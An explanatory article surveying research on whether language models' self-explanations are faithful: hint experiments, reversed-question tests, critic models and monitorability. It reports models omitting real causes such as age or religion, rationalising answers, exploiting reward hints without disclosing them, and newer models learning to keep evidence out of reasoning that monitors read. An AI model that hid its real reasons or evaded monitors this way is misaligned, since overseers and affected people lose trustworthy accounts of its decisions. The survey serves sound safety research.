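# Using a second model to check language models' explanations of themselves

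## Self-explanations, faithfulness and what a second model could check

A self-explanation is a large language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Doctors, lenders and software engineers read self-explanations to decide whether to rely on an answer, and AI safety researchers read them for signs of misbehaviour. Self-explanations often leave out what drove the answer, and some make unsupported claims. One proposed remedy is to have a second model check them. The explainer is the model that gives the answer and writes the explanation, and a critic is any model or program that checks the explanation.

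A model that screens loan applications might reject a 61-year-old who earns $38,000 and asks to borrow $15,000, giving low income as the reason. A tester then resubmits the form with only the age changed, to 34, and the model approves the loan. The model's explanation left out age, even though changing it reversed the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a real case much like this one. They added one sentence about religious affiliation to a loan application, gave both versions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and got different decisions. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, but as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. Neither response cited religion as a factor. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single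 reversal could be an accident. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over 2,500 applications and counted the reversals in each direction, which should be about equal if the sentence had no effect. Instead, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a million such experiments. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion as a reason.

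The term self-explanation comes from work such as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which points out that until recently a separate model or algorithm usually did the explaining. A self-explanation is either a chain of thought, which is reasoning text the model writes before its answer, or a post-hoc explanation, which it writes afterwards. A model's earlier text influences what it writes next, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer, while a post-hoc explanation comes too late to affect it.

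### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two. In their example of the danger, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

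Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that marks the "important" words in a text. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations come with the right answers, even though every explanation is false by design. So a gain in users' performance is no evidence of faithfulness. Neither is a human rating, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a short account of a complicated process always loses something and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one.

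Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split faithfulness into four conditions:

- causal relevance: each written step matters, so that swapping it for its opposite would change the answer;
- causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the written reasoning and not on some ulterior factor;
- completeness: the text discloses all the critical causes;
- soundness: the reasoning meets the normal standards of its field.

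Soundness is an odd item in this list, and Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required. If the loan model had written "rejected because the applicant is 61", the explanation would have been faithful even though the reasoning was indefensible. Barez and colleagues also accept a simplified causal account instead of a transcript of every internal computation, as long as it includes the important causes.

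Many researchers still assume that a chain of thought reflects the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7 per cent of them based a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

### Three faults, and who could notice them

The loan model's explanation could have three kinds of fault. It could contain a factual error, which is a false claim about the input or the world, such as giving the income as $28,000 or citing a lending rule that does not exist. It could contain a false self-report, which is a false claim about the model's own process. Or it could omit a real cause. Factual errors and false self-reports are both unfounded claims, meaning that nothing in the input, the facts or the model's actual process supports them. An omission can occur even when every sentence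 in the explanation is true.

The reversed decision proves that the explanation left out age, but it doesn't show whether income mattered. The model may turn down low earners only when they are old, in which case income was a real cause and the explanation is incomplete, or income may have played no part. To find out, the tester has to go back to the 61-year-old's form and raise the income to $80,000. If the model now approves, low income did matter, but if it still rejects, the stated reason was a false self-report.

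Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers should stop counting omissions as unfaithfulness. A model's computation runs along many paths at once and a paragraph can describe only a few of them, so an omission may just be compression. To test this, they planted a hint that changed a model's answer, then had the model explain that answer many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 tries in close to 90 per cent of cases. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, extra tries barely helped. Some omissions therefore seem to result from limited space, but others don't. This distinction is useful to people studying models, but it does little for the loan applicant, who gets only one explanation, which doesn't mention age.

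Factual errors are the easiest for a reader of the text to notice, at least in principle, because the reader can look at the form or look up the rule. In practice, readers can still miss them. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's claim that stray null characters in a text string would make a program write past the end of its memory. Three judge models accepted the claim, although they had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The claim was wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

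Readers can detect a false self-report from the text alone only when it contradicts something else in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 a few lines later to add up the perimeter. The written steps don't lead to the written answer, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text. By contrast, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had instead combined addition features with a kind of lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". A reader could find no flaw in the description, because it is a correct account of a method that the model did not use.

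When an explanation omits a factor, it gives the reader no claim about that factor to check. A suspicious reader may notice that the loan form includes an age, but every loan form does, so its presence doesn't show that age affected the decision.

### What a critic may have to work with

A text-only critic, which has the least access, sees the question, the answer and the explanation but cannot rerun the explainer or look inside it. The text it sees can vary. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning text, the summary that some companies release in its place, and the polished explanation shown to the user. Each round of processing can remove hedges and changes of direction that would be useful to a critic, and can make the text more coherent than the original.

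A critic that is allowed to rerun the explainer on changed inputs can do what the tester did with the age. In a hiring example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, turns down a candidate for a senior programming job. The researchers ask the model for an edit to the CV, of five words or fewer, that would make it accept the candidate. It changes a biology degree to one in computer science. They then submit the edited CV in a fresh session, where the model has no record of the request. The model accepts the candidate, so the implied explanation, that the degree was the problem, passes the test.

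Reruns can also test whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the explainer will answer altered versions of the question. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores this as (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀), where a₀ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5, half of the possible improvement. Someone who believed the loan model's explanation would wrongly predict that changing the age makes no difference.

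Rerunning a model on an altered input exposes patterns that no single explanation contains. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models real American mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods. Each model saw each application twice, once as recorded and once with two facts about the neighbourhood replaced by those of a mostly white area in the same city region. The applicant's finances were identical within each of the 8,373 pairs. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The fourth, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. Each of its denials, read alone, was a short list of ordinary reasons, but when it denied both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. That difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

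*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes problems with this kind of evidence. A model can change its answer between identical runs or because a comma was removed, and it may ignore an edit because it is answering from memory. A single reversal therefore means little without repeats and harmless control edits. Programs that detect unfaithful reasoning also vary between runs. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on 14,996 reasoning texts and traced over 80 per cent of the instability in their verdicts to this random variation.

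An outside record is better evidence than text or reruns for the claims it covers. If an explanation includes "I ran the tests and they passed", a log of the commands shows whether that is true. If it includes a proof, a proof-checking program can check it line by line. Neither can show why a model rejected a loan application, because no log of that exists.

A critic with the fullest access can read the explainer's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each word, but even this doesn't guarantee that it can tell whether an explanation is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a detector that compares how meaning develops inside the model with how it develops in the visible text. Other researchers alter the activations. Li and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that went with the written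 step "this code has a vulnerability". When they suppressed it, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is borderline evidence of a causal link, since chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty. Barez and colleagues add that the most detailed internal methods scale poorly.

### Why the text does not fix the cause

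The main theoretical argument against text-only critics starts from what they can see, which is the question q, the answer a and the explanation e. However the critic works internally, its verdict is a function of only these inputs, V(q, a, e).

Suppose two loan models receive the same form and both reject the application, model A because of the income and model B because of the age. Both output "reject" with the explanation that the income is too low. The critic gets the same q, a and e from each model, so it must return the same verdict for both. But the explanation is faithful for A and unfaithful for B, so the critic is wrong about one of them.

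Randomizing the critic's verdict does not help. If the critic flags this text with probability p, it errs with probability p on model A and 1 − p on model B. These error rates always add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. A more capable critic does not help either, because it still has the same input. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation, as Li and colleagues put it, so a critic cannot judge it from the text alone.

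The argument assumes only that different causes sometimes produce the same text. The sum 36 + 59 makes this plausible, since a model that did carry the one would have described its method just as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. A critic can still detect inconsistency. When the written steps cannot yield the written answer, as with the triangle, the text cannot be a faithful and complete account of how the model reached that answer. The critic can flag such a case with confidence, though it still cannot identify the real cause.

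Mohammad and colleagues extend the argument to critics that rerun the model. They define a behavioural detector as one that applies a fixed family of changes to the input or the reasoning, records the explainer's responses, and computes a score from that record alone. Suppose the written reasoning produces the answer in one mechanism and plays no part in producing it in another. If both mechanisms respond identically to every change in the family, the detector gives them the same score because their records are the same. The theorem is therefore close to being true by definition.

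It is useful because it shows what to work on. A critic that can change only the purpose of the loan gets the same responses from A and B, so it has to score them alike. If it can change the age, it can tell them apart. A text-only critic can't make any changes, so its limit is fixed. Each useful test that somebody adds reduces the limit on a critic that can rerun the model, but some limit remains, because for any finite set of tests there may be two mechanisms that agree on all of them.

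### Tests of faithfulness as tests of consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the usual tests of faithfulness, which work on inputs and outputs, measure self-consistency, that is, whether a model's outputs fit together. One such test inserts words into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them. Another puts a mistake into the chain of thought and checks whether the answer follows it. A faithful model would pass, but so might a model whose answers and explanations come from separate internal processes that happen to agree. They compare the tester to a policeman who questions a suspect for hours. The suspect's story may have held up only because nobody has asked the right question yet, whereas a test of the model's inner workings would be more like a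 lie detector.

Parcalabescu and Frank supported this by running the existing tests side by side on 11 open models and five tasks, which nobody had done before. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, often scored 0 on one test and 100 on another because it ignored the edits. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and how much to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. In the loan case, age would weigh heavily in the answer and lightly in the explanation. This gets closer to how the model produces its answer, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency.

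Tests that give 1 and 65 per cent for the same model on the same task cannot all be measuring the same thing, and a critic trained on the labels of one such test will learn that test's definition of faithfulness. Some behavioural tests may still bear on faithfulness. The loan applicant wants to know whether age changed the decision, and rerunning the model with a different age answers that without any theory of how the model works internally. Arcuschin and colleagues explicitly take this behavioural approach. They treat the chain of thought as one more output to monitor, and look for factors that change decisions without appearing in it.

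### Traces in the text

The argument about models A and B covers only pairs of cases with identical text, which gives defenders of text-only critics a reply. Across many cases, unfaithful explanations may read differently from faithful ones on average, and a critic can use that difference to help tell them apart.

Suppose that a lender's model rejects 100 applications, 70 because of income and 30 because of age. When age is the cause, the explanation tends to be vaguer, and a phrase like "overall risk profile" appears in 18 of the 30 cases. It also appears in 14 of the 70 income cases. A critic that ignores the text and always guesses "income" is right 70 times. A critic that guesses "age" when the phrase appears and "income" otherwise is right 18 + 56 = 74 times, but it wrongly flags 14 of the 70 sound explanations, a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. It is also still guessing about any single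 explanation that contains the phrase, since only 18 of those 32 rejections were because of age.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give the general form. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and Y some property that a monitor wants to detect. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading Z as well as X. Then

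0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already has X. If the text carries no information about the property, reading it gains nothing. If it carries some, a gain is possible, though a real monitor may fail to collect it, either because it misjudges what the reasoning will lead to or because it fails to recognise the property when it is there.

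Their Y is a property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. A hidden cause is harder to identify, because two different causes can produce the same output. The same principle still applies, so a text-only critic can do better than guessing about causes only to the extent that different causes produce differences in the text.

Barez and colleagues suggest training a critic on such marks. For each prompt, the critic would see one chain of thought that the model really used and one that merely looks plausible, and would learn to tell them apart by their language. They leave open whether such a critic would learn anything meaningful. Even a high score would need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues had a monitor that correctly identified the answers a planted hint had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result didn't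 show that the reasoning text had helped. Experiments are needed to find out whether real explanations carry enough marks to be useful.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The available experiments address different parts of that question. In some, experimenters add a hint or an edit to the input, so they know what changed the answer. This can prove that an explanation omitted a cause, but only a cause they planted. Benchmarks compare critics' verdicts with labels to measure detection and false alarm rates, which are only as trustworthy as the labels. In rewriting experiments, the explainer revises its explanation using a critic's feedback. These can show that the text improved, but a more plausible explanation is easily mistaken for a more faithful one.

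Critics that run tests or consult a record can settle individual claims. Only these critics can distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one with identical text, because they use evidence beyond the text. Training an explainer on a critic's score can remove the signs of unfaithfulness from its explanations. If those signs disappear but the explanations still omit the same causes, the training has taught the explainer to hide them.

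The remaining evidence concerns whether the critic's errors are independent of the explainer's. A shared error is a false claim that two models both accept, and error correlation measures how much more often two models err on the same items than they would by chance. Suppose an explainer makes a false claim in 10 per cent of its explanations and its critic accepts a fifth of false claims. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the explainer's mistakes, 2 per cent of explanations get through with a false claim, but the full 10 per cent do if the critic holds all the same false beliefs. Comparisons between self-checking and outside checking can show whether a different model adds anything that a second look by the same model would not.

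## Experiments that plant a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it

The simplest way to measure how often explanations leave out a cause is to plant one in the question.

### The hint design

For example, an experimenter might give a model a chemistry question with four options, and the model reasons for a few paragraphs and correctly answers B. The experimenter then asks the same question in a fresh session, adding a sentence that says a Stanford chemist favours D. If the model switches to D, the experimenter checks whether its new reasoning acknowledges the chemist. If it gives any other answer, the experimenter discards the case. The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the chemist. A model that follows the hint 200 times and acknowledges it 50 times scores 25 per cent.

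The hint has to point to a wrong answer, because if a model answers B both with and without a hint towards B, the experimenter can't tell whether the hint had any effect. If the answer changes to the option the hint names, and nothing else in the prompt has changed, the hint is almost certainly one of the causes. The tester who changed the age on the loan form used the same logic, but here the experimenter chose the cause in advance and knows which words to look for in the explanation.

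The experimenter still doesn't know the other causes, so reasoning that mentions the chemist passes the test even if the rest of it is invented. The design also misses every case where the hint affected the model without changing its answer, for instance by lowering its confidence in B from near certainty to a bare preference. Nor can the experimenter use it to measure a critic's false alarm rate, because that requires explanations known to be sound, and an explanation that mentions the hint may have other faults.

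### The first results

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the design to Turpin, Michael and colleagues, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. They gave models tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and added features to the prompts that favoured one answer. Some prompts credited an answer to an authority, while others contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the features.

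Companies later began to sell reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. They tried six kinds of hint:

- an opinion attributed to someone the model might defer to;
- a claim that the model itself had chosen this option before;
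- a visual pattern that marks out the option;
- metadata that appears to contain the answer key;
- a piece of grading code that reveals the expected answer;
- an answer that someone obtained improperly.

Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, which fits poorly with Zaman and Srivastava's suggestion that omissions are a kind of compression.

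Chen and colleagues also tested whether further training would help. They used outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right final answer and ignores how it got there. The hope was that a model that came to rely more on its written reasoning might include more of what matters in it. Disclosure rose modestly, then levelled off. In other training runs, the models learned to collect the reward by exploiting hints, but their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. A critic looking for the shortcut in those texts would almost always have missed it.

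### Twelve open-weight models

Two models provide little evidence for a general claim. Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download) from nine developers. He used 498 questions: 300 from MMLU, across 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs.

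Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought in which the answer had moved to the hinted option openly depended on the hint or only mentioned it in passing. Its instructions specified the kind of hint and the option it favoured. A critic in ordinary use doesn't have this information, so these rates measure how often explainers disclose a cause, and a critic that has to work out what to look for could do worse.

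The models disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, although a different way of judging the same texts gave 82.6 per cent. The lowest rate was 39.7 per cent, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the difference; for example, two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. Newer models disclosed the hint more often than older ones in both families where Young could compare them.

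In Young's tests, DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8 per cent, nearly double the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Whatever the reasons, the results for nominally the same model differ by 36 points, so a single disclosure rate can't be treated as a fact about it.

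The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model did. The table shows the five text hints, each of which Young tried in 5,976 runs.

| What the hint claims | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Share of these that disclosed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
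| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models most often left out the hints that involve social pressure and most often disclosed the ones that involve breaking rules, whereas Young had expected them to leave out the subtle ones. He suggests that safety training teaches models to flag ethical violations. The wording may also have contributed, since the hint about the stolen key told the model to use the information, which gave it an obvious reason to mention the hint. The overall disclosure rate of 69.7 per cent is somewhat inflated, because the hints that changed the most answers were also the ones the models disclosed most. Weighting the five hints equally lowers the rate to 63 per cent.

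Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the professor in 24.2 per cent of cases and the grader in 96.4 per cent. Neither rate would help predict how often it would mention an applicant's age. A high disclosure rate for one planted cause is weak evidence about other causes, and the causes that matter in practice are usually not planted.

Chance may explain part of the low score for the earlier-conversation hint. Suppose that a model, asked the same question twice without a hint, changes its answer 6 times in 100, and that these changes fall evenly on the other three options. Then 2 in 100 answers will land on the hinted option by accident. The earlier-conversation hint moved only 11 answers in 100, so 2 of those 11 would be accidents. In those cases the hint had no influence for the reasoning to disclose, yet the experiment counts the reasoning as unfaithful. Correcting for this would raise the score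 from 35.5 to about 43 per cent, still the lowest in the table. The 6 per cent is invented, and we can't calculate the real figure from Young's data because he ran each question without a hint only once. He set the models to pick the most likely word at every step, which reduces such accidental changes. The sixth hint, which moved the favoured option to the top of the list, produced only 186 changed answers, so chance could account for a large part of them. Young left this hint out of the comparison.

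### Reasoning text and answer text

Most of these models write out their reasoning and then a final answer addressed to the user. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "grader". This test is cruder than the judge's, because a passing mention counts. These words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

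Young describes this as suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives a letter and a line of chemistry has little room for anything else. Whatever the reason for the omission, a text-only critic has a fair chance of finding the planted hint in the raw reasoning, but the hint is usually missing from the reply the user sees. In these experiments, the critic could still find the hint in the question, because a stray remark about a Stanford professor is hard to overlook, unlike the age on a loan form.

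### Reversed questions, with no hint

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the hints are artificial, because few real prompts give away the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning in responses to plain factual questions with no hints added.

Researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". The correct answer is yes to exactly one of these questions. A model that doesn't know the facts might get either one wrong, but if a model tends to answer yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, something its arguments don't mention is influencing its answers.

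In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it did not mention the hemispheres, reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 out of 200 to the second.

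The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about things like release dates, lengths and locations. Each of 15 models from six developers, along with one model that had received no training as an assistant, answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. A model that says yes 10 times out of 10 when yes is right, and 5 times out of 10 when it is wrong, just qualifies.
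- Across all the questions of that type, half of which deserve a yes, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 per cent.
- The version it did worse on was the one where the right answer went against that lean.

The last two conditions require the error to fit a tendency that shows up across many questions, because a model may simply be confused about one film or one river.

| Model | Share of pairs that counted as unfaithful |
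|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. Letting that model reason for longer made it slightly worse. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it often declined to answer for lack of information, but with 64,000 it kept reasoning and made up grounds for answering yes or no.

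Arcuschin and colleagues concede that something other than rationalisation could produce this pattern. Rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and it may then reason honestly from the wrong ones. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only visible fault was a change in the facts, such as different release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers also found that a model's activations partly revealed the lean before it had written any reasoning. This is decent evidence that the lean comes first in some cases, but it doesn't establish how many.

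A critic that sees only the text can do more here than with planted hints. In every unfaithful pair, the model gets one of the two questions wrong, and its defense of the wrong answer usually contains a false date or a bad argument that a knowledgeable critic could flag. But the critic would report only a factual error, because it couldn't tell from the text that the model had leaned towards answering "no" from the start. To detect that lean, the critic must be able to run the explainer again on the reversed question.

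The same paper includes a model's unfounded claim about its own process that a reader can spot from the text alone. The researchers gave six models problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and looked at correct answers that rested on illogical steps. One problem was to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works, tried a single example for n = 2, and wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" no n greater than 1 was possible. The answer is right, but the solution contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new session, it called the deduction invalid.

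### Why the rates are so much lower

In hint studies, models leave out the cause in 10 to 75 per cent of cases, while the figure for the reversed questions is at most 13 per cent. Much of the gap comes from the denominator. Hint studies count only the cases where the hint changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair of questions, including the great majority where no lean had any visible effect. Young's models left out the hint in 3,115 of the 10,276 cases where a text hint had changed the answer, or 30 per cent. As a share of all 29,880 runs with a text hint, the same 3,115 cases make up 10 per cent.

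The planted causes also differ in strength. A sentence that names an answer has a strong effect, while a lean towards yes matters mainly when the model is unsure. The criteria are also strict, so a lean that changed a few answers in ten would fall short of the 50-point threshold.

Removing ambiguous questions, those where one could defensibly answer yes to both orderings or no to both, lowered the rates further. In earlier versions of the dataset, they ranged from 3.2 to 19.6 per cent. The researchers estimate that about 2 per cent of the final questions are still ambiguous. That is more than the measured rate for each of the five best models in the table, so the small differences among those models may mean very little, but ambiguity can't explain the 13 per cent rate for GPT-4o-mini.

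So the low figures show that one hidden cause, a lean towards yes or no, rarely decides a good model's answer to a factual comparison, which doesn't establish that explanations are nearly always faithful outside the laboratory. In the loan experiment with the added religious affiliation, where the researchers looked only at decisions that flipped, most responses left out the cause.

The objection that the hints are artificial is also weaker for two of them, because people often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or remind it of what it said last time. Young's models disclosed these two hints least.

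### Whether an unmentioned hint does any harm

Another objection is that explanations do omit hints, but the omission may not matter. Taking a professor's word is often sensible, and a student who asks a chemistry question wants an answer about chemistry. Explanations that omit a cause can still help a reader predict what the model will do in other cases.

Some evidence suggests that models mostly omit harmless hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If that held generally, a critic could worry less about omissions. But Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, and the same model still failed to disclose a quarter of those that worked. Omitting a helpful hint can also do harm later. A user who sees a run of correct answers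 with convincing chemistry will trust the model's chemistry, and that trust will be misplaced when the hint is wrong or missing.

A better defence of reading the text is that causes requiring more reasoning than a hint are harder to leave out. A model can copy a letter from an answer key without reasoning, so it doesn't have to write about the key. If a cause takes many steps to act on, such as a plan to make faulty code pass its tests, the model may need to write those steps down to carry them out. On this view, hint studies test a text-only critic on its worst case. Young cites Baker and colleagues for a related point, that a chain of thought can be very informative about misbehaviour even when it isn't strictly faithful. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, supports this. It reports that monitors do better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone, and that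 longer chains are typically easier to monitor. It also counts tests that intervene on the input as one of three standard ways to measure how well a monitor can read a model.

The scope of this defence depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and that amount grew quickly during 2026.

### Models that need to write less

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let a monitor catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

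A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures. Researchers had models solve mathematics problems without writing out their working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

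Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning contains, but they still usually fail. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on 13 models that had to solve a problem while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. They followed the rule between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. Often they noted in the reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then broke it again. They did worse when they reasoned for longer.

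By December that reassurance had weakened. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In documentation for Astra quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI writes that the model often produces shorter chains of thought that "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs".

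OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines the reasons. Models reason better without text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what they write. In the March study, however, one small model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, so the effect evidently depends on the training. The November paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can read a model, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

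This is a more serious problem for a text-only critic than any of the hint studies. Deciding on a loan application or answering an exam question takes a person well under 40 minutes. If a model can do work of that size without writing, then it doesn't need written reasoning for such tasks, and causes less trivial than a copied letter can also stay out of the text. The text then carries less information about the cause, so under the bound given by Anwar and colleagues, even an ideal reader gains less from it.

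A critic that can rerun the explainer can find causes more easily than one that can only read its explanation. The hint design finds the cause by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint, which would work just as well if the model wrote no reasoning. The critic needs text only to check whether the model disclosed the hint.

The trend may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training, and monitoring improved in all three. It is less clear whether this would make models mention hidden causes. Several paragraphs of chemistry arguing for D are highly informative about the answer D, so a model can earn the reward by writing them without mentioning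 the professor.

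## Benchmarks of how well models judge explanations

Benchmarks measure how well a model judges explanations when, as in ordinary use, it isn't told whether there is a problem to find. In the hint experiments, the judge model was told which hint to look for. To build a benchmark, researchers label a set of explanations as good or bad, have models judge them without seeing the labels, and compare the verdicts with the labels.

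### Scoring a critic

Suppose a set contains 100 explanations, 20 of them unfaithful. A critic flags 25, and 15 of those really are unfaithful. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Its recall, the share of the unfaithful explanations that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

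The F1 here is 0.67, which many papers write as 67. A critic that never flags anything would match the labels on 80 out of 100 explanations, but its F1 would be zero because it would miss the other 20.

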